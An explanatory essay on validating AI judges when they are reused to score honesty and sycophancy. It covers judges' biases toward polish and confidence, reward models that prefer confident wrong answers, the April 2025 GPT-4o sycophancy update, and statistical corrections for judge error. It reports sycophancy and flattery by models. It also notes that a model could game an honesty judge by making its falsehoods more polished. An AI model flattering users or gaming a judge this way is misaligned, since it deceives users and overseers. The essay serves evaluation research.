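A model that won 40 per cent of its comparisons would still win about 35 per cent if every answer contained a factual error, but fewer than 2 per cent if every answer had a sarcastic tone. The factual errors would reduce its win rate by only about 13 per cent in relative terms, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use such scores as evidence of accuracy.

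The comparison between the two edits is unfair, though, because the error usually affected only one statement. In the published example, a long plan for building a chatbot contains one line of bad advice, not to put data into a consistent format, while the sarcastic version is scornful from beginning to end. A fairer comparison would set one false statement against one rude sentence. The test also had no human baseline, and many people would prefer a helpful answer with one mistake to one that insults them throughout. The loss from shortening is harder to defend because the rubric listed conciseness as a merit, although cutting an answer to the minimum also removes useful explanation.

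One check supported the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Adding real but often unnecessary references to the answers to make them look authoritative cut the score by almost half, and the judge often described the citations as unnecessary. Looking scholarly was therefore not enough to earn a high score, whatever style the judge was rewarding.

### Twenty-one newer judges and 87 attributes

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, choose the better answer in each pair. In separate requests, the judges chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, from humour to harmfulness. The researchers repeated every attribute question with the answers in the opposite order and discarded the result if the judge chose a different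 answer.

They then predicted each judge's overall choice from its own attribute judgments:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge consistently found more of an attribute in answer A, −1 if it consistently found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. Each w is that attribute's weight, b allows for a general tendency to choose A or B, and σ converts the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For 19 of the judges, this formula predicted about 82 per cent of choices correctly.

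In the table, influence is the average size of an attribute's weight, scaled so that 1 is average. The next column shows how often the answer with more of the attribute won according to the dataset's own label, which came from people, an AI model or a benchmark. The last column shows how often two judges agreed on the attribute when they disagreed about which answer was better.

| Attribute | Influence on verdict | Answer with more of it won | Judges agreed on it despite choosing different winners |
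|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 39.3% | 91.5% |
| Correctness of final answer | 3.94 | 78.8% | 66.0% |
| Hallucination | 2.30 | 44.9% | 89.2% |
| Calibration | 1.94 | 75.2% | 62.4% |
| Sycophancy | 1.72 | 51.8% | 84.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 73.7% | 64.2% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 58.7% | 92.5% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 54.3% | 89.4% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 61.2% | 84.5% |

This appears to reverse the 2024 result. Harmfulness and correctness had far more influence than length or formatting. The labelled winner was usually the answer that judges considered more accurate, and correctness favoured it in all 17 datasets. The effect of style varied, with the wordier answer winning 79 per cent of the time in one dataset and 27 per cent in another.

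Newer judges may well give more weight to substance. The two studies also calculate influence differently. The newer method can understate the influence of style because verbosity, elaboration, detail and depth overlap heavily, and the model may divide their shared influence into several small weights. The harmfulness weight, however, matters only when judges find a difference in harm, and they did so consistently in only about an eighth of pairs.

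A larger problem is that the judges supplied the attribute scores themselves, so their preferences aren't being compared with an independent measure. Their accuracy scores may largely reflect their overall impression of each answer (a halo effect). Several results suggest this. The answer judges rated more respectful won 73.4 per cent of the time, and the one they rated more factually accurate won 73.7 per cent. The answer they rated as having less hallucination won only 55.1 per cent of the time, although factual accuracy and hallucination should be near opposites. Each figure is based on different pairs of answers, which may explain part of the gap, but it's hard to see why the figures would differ so much if both scores were good measures of truthfulness.

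The last column of the table is also relevant to honesty scores. When two judges preferred different answers, they nearly always agreed on which was longer, but they agreed on which was more accurate only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

A model is usually called "calibrated" if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80 per cent of the statements it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. Judges can't observe this in a single pair of answers, so they could say only which answer's tone seemed to suit its content. The 75.2 per cent figure shows that such answers tend to win, but doesn't show that models with higher quality scores are better calibrated.

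Cao and colleagues also adapted judges to new purposes by keeping each judge's attribute judgments and learning new weights for them from a sample of each dataset's labels. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. Nearly a third of the gain came from one dataset in which the labels could be inferred from style. The experiment suggests that a quality judge's verdict can hide information that is useful for another attribute. But recovering that information required labels for the new target, which people hope to avoid collecting when they reuse a judge.

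### Answers that admit doubt

Honesty includes admitting doubt, and researchers have directly tested how judges respond to it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the facts. The judges only had to decide whether each answer was correct, given a reference answer, so the added phrases should have made no difference. The table shows the results for answers originally written by GPT-4.

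| Judge | Right answers marked right: plain | Same answers with doubt added | Wrong answers marked wrong: plain | Same answers with doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |

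Four of the five judges marked more answers wrong when the answers expressed doubt. Because they were penalising the doubt itself, their accuracy rose on wrong answers and fell on right ones. GPT-4 Turbo leaned slightly the other way. But when judges had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, adding doubt to only the right answer lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 92.9 to 86.3 per cent and GPT-4o's from 93.3 to 88.3 per cent.

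The bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5's 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

Human judges were barely affected. They were 87.3 per cent accurate on plain answers and 87.0 per cent accurate on answers that expressed doubt. Only nine people took part, and they too had the reference answers. But Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had to find errors for themselves, reported more errors in cautious answers. People may therefore share the bias when they can't check the facts.

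Ignoring doubt is right for a judge of correctness but wrong for a judge of honesty, which should treat a confident falsehood as worse than a tentative one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) turns this into a standard for reward models:

r(right) ≥ r(right, with doubt) ≥ r(wrong, with doubt) ≥ r(wrong)

The reason for this order becomes clear from the incentives it creates. Suppose a model is right with probability p. Expressing doubt costs it L points of reward if the answer is right and gains it G points if the answer is wrong. Doubt then pays on average when

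(1 − p)·G > p·L, which means p < G / (G + L)

G is the reward a model gains by expressing doubt when its answer is wrong, and L is the reward it loses by doing so when its answer is right. If G is 3 and L is 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by expressing doubt whenever it has less than a 75 per cent chance of being right. If the reward model scores confident wrong answers above doubtful ones, G is negative. Then, as long as L is positive, expressing doubt lowers the expected reward however unsure the model is.

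*One Bias After Another* reports that real reward models fail in this way. All those tested significantly preferred the direct wrong answer. When the right answer expressed doubt, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. The researchers' correction reduced the bias in all the reward models, so it isn't unavoidable in such judges. But a developer who trained a model on one of the uncorrected reward models would be rewarding it for sounding sure of itself, even if the reward model agreed very closely with human preferences.

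This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that judges hardly notice when a scientific claim loses its hedge, but the hedge in "may reduce pain" is much less conspicuous than "I'm not sure, but". Training would reward a model for dropping conspicuous hedges and barely penalize it for dropping subtle ones.

Results for ordinary answers look less alarming than those for edited ones. In Cao and colleagues' data, the answer with more hedging was labelled the winner 54.3 per cent of the time. Models tend to hedge where a careful person would, and adding doubt to an answer regardless of the topic may lower a judge's score more than natural caution does. The reward models' preference for confident errors is still a concern, because those comparisons kept the content the same.

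### Flattery

Sycophancy is harder to test, but the basic design is simple. A researcher asks the model a question with a known answer, insists on a wrong one, and counts how often the model gives in. The available comparisons between sycophancy and preference scores are less direct than this test.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared ordinary answers with versions edited to be sycophantic. People chose the sycophantic version about 50 per cent of the time, and AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues' figure of 51.8 per cent for sycophancy fits the human result, since most of their labels came from people. A judge could thus agree well with people on ordinary answers and still favour flattery far more than they do. Its score would then be a poor guide even to human preference, the attribute it was validated for, when answers differ in how much they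 flatter the user.

A safety score can't replace a direct test of sycophancy. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had a Gemini model score 8,830 answers from eight Gemini models for sycophancy, untruthfulness and refusal. The judge's verdict on whether a model had refused or complied explained only 29 per cent of the variance in sycophancy scores. This is because some prompts asked for help with something unethical, which a model can refuse, while others demanded praise for the user's intelligence. The demands for praise drew much more sycophancy than the unethical requests (3.27 against 1.72 on a five-point scale).

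The same judge's scores for sycophancy and untruthfulness had a correlation of 0.40, so answers it rated more sycophantic also tended to be rated less truthful. Because one judge gave both scores, some of that correlation may be a halo effect, in which the judge's impression of one attribute influences its score for the other. The human check does little to settle this, because the five raters were Keough and four people close to him, three of them relatives. He discloses these relationships and treats the ratings as a consistency check rather than independent evidence.

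### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains how the company came to release a model that did well on general measures but badly on sycophancy. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised poor ideas and validated their doubts and anger, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update.

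According to OpenAI, the update looked good in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable results. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

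The general results were favourable despite a serious fault in an attribute that nobody had measured. The users' approval in the live comparison may have been genuine. People can enjoy flattery in a single conversation and still be worse off for it, so a more accurate measure of their immediate preference wouldn't have prevented the release.

The case is weaker evidence about AI judges in particular, because OpenAI did not publish the scores and relied on real users' reactions as well as automated tests. One failure also cannot show how often such failures happen, because a company has no reason to publish a long explanation when a model that scores well on quality is also honest. Estimating that would require quality scores and direct sycophancy tests for a long run of updates, including those that caused no problems.

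## How to validate a judge for a new attribute

Kane's advice to write out the argument behind a test score and start with its most doubtful link also works for AI judges.

Suppose a company has a judge whose quality ratings agree well with people's. The company gives the judge an honesty rubric and runs it on 10,000 answers from its medical chatbot. The judge flags 12 per cent of them as dishonest, and the company wants to report that about 12 per cent of the chatbot's answers are dishonest.

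| Assumption behind the report | How it could fail | Cheap first test |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric covers the dishonesty the company cares about | It ignores misleading omissions | Two people who know the subject apply it separately to 20 varied answers |
| The judge reacts to dishonesty and not to something else | It trusts confident, well-organised answers | Run it on 20 polished falsehoods and 20 blunt truths |
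| Its false alarms and misses cancel out | It misses far more than it wrongly flags | Label a small random sample |
| The 10,000 answers resemble what users get | Testers wrote the questions | Compare them with real users' questions |

When a judge was originally used to assess quality, the second assumption is usually the weakest. Testing it takes 40 answers and perhaps an afternoon. If the judge catches only 8 of the 20 polished falsehoods, it probably catches between 22 and 61 per cent of such answers overall, and the company should change the rubric or the judge before going further. If it catches all 20, it could still miss up to 14 per cent of such answers overall, but a full study is worth the money.

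### Defining the attribute

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, sensibly recommend using a judge only for attributes that a rubric can define, and ordinary code for anything that code can check. They dropped one of their attributes, clinical accuracy, because its prompt overlapped heavily with the prompt for correctness.

A clear definition doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), three researchers used a three-level rubric to label 50 answers to difficult cases, without seeing the AI judges' labels. They agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.95, so the rubric was clear enough for people. The judges' kappa with the researchers' majority label was 0.71, and agreement was weaker on questions where the facts were uncertain. On those questions, the researchers wanted the model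 to ask for clarification or decline to answer, but the judges tended to reward responses that added caveats and then gave a definite answer. That is a serious fault in an honesty judge, and anyone who checked only the overall agreement of 84 per cent would have missed it.

### Choosing which answers to label

The labelled sample should contain plenty of answers that are well written but false, or badly written but honest. Suppose the company's judge catches 85 per cent of plainly written falsehoods but only 40 per cent of polished ones. If five in every nine of the chatbot's falsehoods are polished, the judge catches 60 per cent overall. A sample with few polished falsehoods would give a much higher catch rate.

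The company can first sort its 10,000 answers by quality score and honesty flag. The score and flag conflict in two of the four groups: high-quality answers that the judge flagged, and low-quality answers that it passed. But the polished falsehoods that the judge missed are in a third group, among thousands of good answers that it rightly passed, so labelling only flagged answers would never find them. The company is more likely to find these falsehoods if it includes questions whose answers experts have already settled, and answers on which another developer's model disagrees with the judge. It can use controlled edits to create any kind of case that is still scarce.

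The overall figures will be distorted if the company oversamples conflicts. If polished falsehoods made up 80 per cent of the labelled falsehoods, the judge would appear to catch 49 per cent instead of 60. To correct this, the company has to choose answers at random within each group and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that an answer with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten answers. Hand-picked examples have no such weights, so they can reveal a fault but can't show how common it is.

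### Getting independent labels

The people who label the answers shouldn't see the judge's scores. If the attribute is honesty, they also need the knowledge and time to find out what is true.

When an answer has more than one reasonable label, a simpler alternative to collecting them all is to have raters choose "maybe" whenever both yes and no are defensible, as Guerdan and colleagues propose. The statistical methods described below treat the human label as the truth. Guerdan and colleagues point out that forcing raters to choose one label can therefore make an estimate misleading even when the statistics are otherwise sound.

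A check on the right attribute needn't be large. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) used automatic labels to count how often a model gave a successful harmful answer. One person then labelled up to 300 of the answers by hand. The automatic labels were right on 93.3 per cent of the 300, and the automatic rate differed from the human one by at most 2.7 percentage points. Those figures imply 20 errors, 14 in one direction and 6 in the other, which partly cancelled out and made the rate more accurate than the individual labels. The check was limited to one annotator and one test setting, but it measured the same attribute that the study reported.

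### Measuring what the errors depend on

Two figures describe the judge's errors: sensitivity, the share of dishonest answers it flags, and specificity, the share of honest answers it passes. Both have to be measured separately for each attribute. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) goes further and trains a separate model on expert labels for every combination of judge, task and attribute, to predict when that judge's score will be close to an expert's.

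The same labels can test discriminant validity. The company splits the answers into polished and plain ones, then compares how often the judge catches dishonest answers of each kind and how often it raises false alarms on honest ones. The gap between 85 and 40 per cent in the invented case shows that polish is affecting the honesty score. If the experts also rate quality, the company can apply Campbell and Fiske's conditions too. A judge that fails these conditions may do better when it scores honesty in a separate call, but the company would then have to measure the errors again.

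### Correcting the flagged rate

The share of answers that a judge flags includes correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with alternatives.

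The company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 for honesty, so its flagged rate of 12 per cent becomes

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.55 ≈ 12.7 per cent

Now suppose the company skips the honesty labels and borrows the figures from its quality study, in which both sensitivity and specificity were 0.90:

(0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5 per cent

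The borrowed figures make the chatbot's rate of dishonesty look like a fifth of its true value. Reporting the raw 12 per cent would have been far better, but that figure is close to the true rate only by luck, because the judge's two kinds of error almost cancel. Among every 1,000 answers, the judge misses 51 of the 127 dishonest ones and wrongly flags 44 of the 873 honest ones. The same judge would flag 5.6 per cent of answers from a chatbot that was dishonest 1 per cent of the time, and 21.5 per cent from one that was dishonest 30 per cent of the time.

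The correction also fails when the judge flags very few answers. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5 per cent of answers even if they are all honest, and if it flags fewer, the formula gives a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often items from different peer reviews were similar. Its judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, so the paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge called fewer than 3.2 per cent of pairs similar.

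A flagged rate of zero doesn't show that there are no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover defects from a flagged rate of zero, so only independent human checks could have found them. The same study also warns against mixing units. Its judge caught about a fifth of the *types* of defect, but if flags are counted by conversation turn, the formula needs the share of faulty *turns* the judge catches, which is a different quantity.

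### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to sharpen them. Experts label a small random sample, the judge scores both that sample and the much larger unlabelled set, and the difference between its two flagged rates adjusts the experts' figure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a refined version, called PPI++, roughly as follows:

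estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. It is close to zero for a useless judge, which leaves the experts' rate unchanged, and about 0.58 for the company's judge.

Say the experts label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 25 dishonest, or 12.5 per cent. The judge flags 23 of the 200, or 11.5 per cent, against 12 per cent of all 10,000. The sample seems to contain slightly too few suspicious answers, so the estimate rises a little:

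0.125 + 0.58 × (0.120 − 0.115) ≈ 12.8 per cent

With 200 random labels, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error is 3.8 percentage points. It would be 4.6 if we used the experts' labels alone, and 6.9 if we used the labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and then applied the correction in the previous section. The correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge, partly because 25 dishonest answers are too few to narrow the judge's sensitivity beyond a range of 0.41 to 0.77.

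With PPI++, 200 expert labels give the company about the precision of 290, a useful but modest gain. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, they would give the precision of nearly 1,000. Either way, the labels have to measure honesty and come from this chatbot's answers, so even a thousand labels for quality would contribute nothing.

The usual form of the method also needs a random sample, so a sample with extra conflicting cases has to be weighted first. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on AI evaluation fixes the sampling plan in advance. It develops a version of the method for rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

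### When the judge, the rubric or the model changes

Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it uses only the two error rates, so the labelled set can contain a different share of dishonest answers from the set being judged. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the two sets differ. The older correction's advantage holds only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether an answer is really honest.

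A polished writing style breaks that condition. If a new version of the chatbot writes nine in ten of its falsehoods in a polished style, the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to about 0.45. The judge may still flag 12 per cent of answers, but the true rate of falsehoods is now 17.7 per cent.

Fiedler shows how much damage this can do with real models. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions with known answers, and both were much worse at marking Gemma's. Youden's J measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so random guessing scores 0. Mistral Large, one of the judges, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy, in percentage points.

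| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates moved a wrong answer further from the truth, and the resulting range gave no sign of the error. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. In mathematics, where the judges' quality differed less between the models, the shared correction still reported a clear lead for Qwen when the two were practically tied. These results cover two school subjects and two small models, chosen partly to show a failure, but the attribute was correctness throughout. If error rates can change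 this much between two models' answers, a company has little reason to expect them to stay the same when it switches from judging quality to judging honesty.

Not every change calls for new labels:

| What changed | What the company can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model or the wording of its prompt | The labelled answers | Run the new judge on them |
| The definition of honesty | The answers, without their labels | Label them again |
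| The chatbot or its users' questions | The definition and the instructions to experts | Label a sample of new answers |

For the first row, if developers keep rewording the prompt until the judge does well on the same labelled answers, they need a fresh labelled set to find out whether it really improved.

### Screening judges without labels

Some checks need no human labels. DeShong and colleagues built a six-stage procedure for choosing a judge for an AI coach that teaches dental hygiene. Five judges scored 1,200 answers on seven attributes, including correctness, safety and hallucination (inventing claims). Three of the judges could run on local hardware, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were commercial.

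The early stages caught real problems. One local judge, Gemma 4 31B, left 137 scores blank. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets. Another useful test used 35 answers that had hit a length limit, nearly all of which ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four judges gave these answers much lower relevance scores. Granite 4.2 30B gave them 0.979 on average, against 0.992 for other answers, which is clearly wrong even to someone without dental expertise.

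The researchers then compared each local judge with the commercial judges, using the commercial judges' agreement with each other as the standard. Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 were statistically indistinguishable from that standard on six of the seven attributes and went through to the next stage. But the two commercial judges' safety scores had a correlation of only 0.34, so matching the standard on safety is little evidence that a local judge is valid. GPT-6.1 Sol gave one version of the coach an average safety score of 0.82, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same answers an average of 0.97.

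The pass rule also illustrates the mistake this procedure is meant to prevent, which is trusting a judge on one attribute because it passed on others. A judge advanced if it passed on at least four of seven attributes. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the results, though they report that any threshold from two to six would have led to the same choice. Qwen3.8 advanced despite doing badly on instruction following, the attribute on which Gemma matched the standard. The researchers flagged this weakness, and users should not use Qwen3.8 to judge instruction following.

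Disagreement among judges is probably most useful for choosing which answers experts should read. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers for hallucination that no other judge flagged. It may have detected hallucinations the others missed, or it may have been oversensitive. DeShong and colleagues plan to send those answers to experts, but they haven't yet carried out the expert review. They also say that judges can agree and all be wrong.

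Developers can also run generated test cases, such as those from Dev and colleagues' toolkit, before they collect any labels. In the toolkit's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy varied most from test to test on student essays and least on harmful content, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. Most of the tests have only ten items, so a judge that gets them all right could still have an error rate of about 25%. The reliability statistics that Zhu examined need no labels either, but he concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires correct labels or deliberate changes to the prompt.

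### What two published tools checked

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has released two widely used tools in which AI judges score many kinds of misbehaviour. One is *Petri* (2025), in which a model holds long conversations with the model under test, starting from short written scenarios. A judge then scores the transcripts for attributes including deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. The first release covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 scenarios.

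Anthropic describes a modest use for the scores, which is to bring the most concerning transcripts to human reviewers, who read them before anyone draws a conclusion. Other researchers have used the scores as results in themselves. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had GPT-5.5 conduct and judge 1,500 Petri conversations for each of several ways of filtering training data, and compared the average scores for concerning behaviour. The averages ranged from 2.82 to 3.04 on a ten-point scale. The researchers drew only a narrow conclusion because conversations about the same type of failure tend to get similar scores. A gap this small could also arise if training changed the model's style and the judge reacted to that. Ruling this out would require human labels for transcripts from each version of the model.

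Bloom, the second tool, generates a set of tests for any behaviour that a user describes. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, Anthropic compared 11 possible judges with human labels on 40 transcripts covering different behaviours, and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated best with the labels. Many developers do less, but 40 transcripts are few to spread over several behaviours. A correlation of 0.80 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.89 on 40 transcripts, but 0.34 to 0.95 on ten transcripts for a single behaviour. A correlation across behaviours can also be high simply because some behaviours appear in most transcripts and others in few.

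The main figure Anthropic reports from Bloom is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. A correlation can't validate that figure, because it doesn't show whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient at the cut-off.

In a more persuasive check, Anthropic instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and tested whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. Rubinlake reports that it succeeded for nine. For the tenth, self-promotion, human reviewers found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so Bloom may have been right to find no difference. The results show that the scores respond to each behaviour when it is deliberate and frequent. Anthropic could extend the check into a test of discriminant validity by seeing whether the self-promoting model's scores for the other nine behaviours stay low.

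Anthropic tells users to specify the behaviour precisely and inspect a few sample tests before running Bloom at scale. Because users can invent any behaviour, only they can validate the judge for it.

### How much checking is enough

Expert labels are expensive. If two experts each spend ten minutes on each of 200 answers, they need about 67 hours in total for one attribute, and many teams want scores for a dozen. Whether a rough signal from a judge that hasn't been validated this way is better than none depends on how the team will use it.

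| What the score decides | What has to be true | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers people read | Flagged answers are worse than average | A few dozen conflicting cases, plus some unflagged answers |
| Which of two models is more honest | The judge errs about equally on both | Labels for both models |
| What rate to publish | The errors are known for these answers | A random sample of labelled answers |
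| Which answers to block | Errors are tolerable at the chosen cut-off | Sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off |
| What a model learns in training | Higher scores still mean more honesty after training | New labels after each round |

The company's mediocre judge is good enough for the first purpose. About 64 per cent of the answers it flags are dishonest, compared with 13 per cent of answers picked at random, so a reviewer who reads the flagged answers finds about five times as many dishonest ones in the same time. It would be wasteful to require 200 labels before using the judge this way. The same judge would be a poor filter, because it lets through 40 per cent of dishonest answers, and a worse training target, because a model could raise its score by making its false answers more polished.

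Disagreement among experts is a harder objection. Sometimes they disagree because the definition is vague, and rewriting it helps. But they can also understand the definition perfectly and still differ over whether, say, a reassuring simplification is dishonest. A single number from an AI judge doesn't settle such a dispute, so the company can report a range instead. If experts agree that 10 per cent of answers are dishonest and are divided over another 6 per cent, the rate is between 10 and 16 per cent depending on the definition, and a judge that gives 14 per cent is counting some of the disputed answers as dishonest.

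### What to report

Fiedler offers a seven-point checklist for reporting judge-based results, and Zhu adds four lines about reliability. Most of their advice fits into a short list:

- whether the figure is raw or corrected, and by what method;
- how many labels there were, and whether they came from the same model's answers;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with their ranges, and separately for each line of a checklist if it used one;
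- for a comparison, how much the judge's accuracy differs between the two models;
- which sources of uncertainty the margin of error includes;
- beside any reliability coefficient, how many answers there were and how much they varied.

When the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against picking whichever method gives the most favourable result. If a judge is reused for a new attribute, the report also needs to state which attribute the labels measured and how the labellers defined it.

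For the medical chatbot, the report could be two or three sentences long: "We estimate that 12.8 per cent of answers (9 to 17 per cent) contained a false or misleading medical claim. Two pharmacists labelled 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the judge's scores, and we combined their labels with the judge's verdicts on 10,000 answers. The judge caught 15 of the 25 answers in the sample that contained such a claim and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 175."
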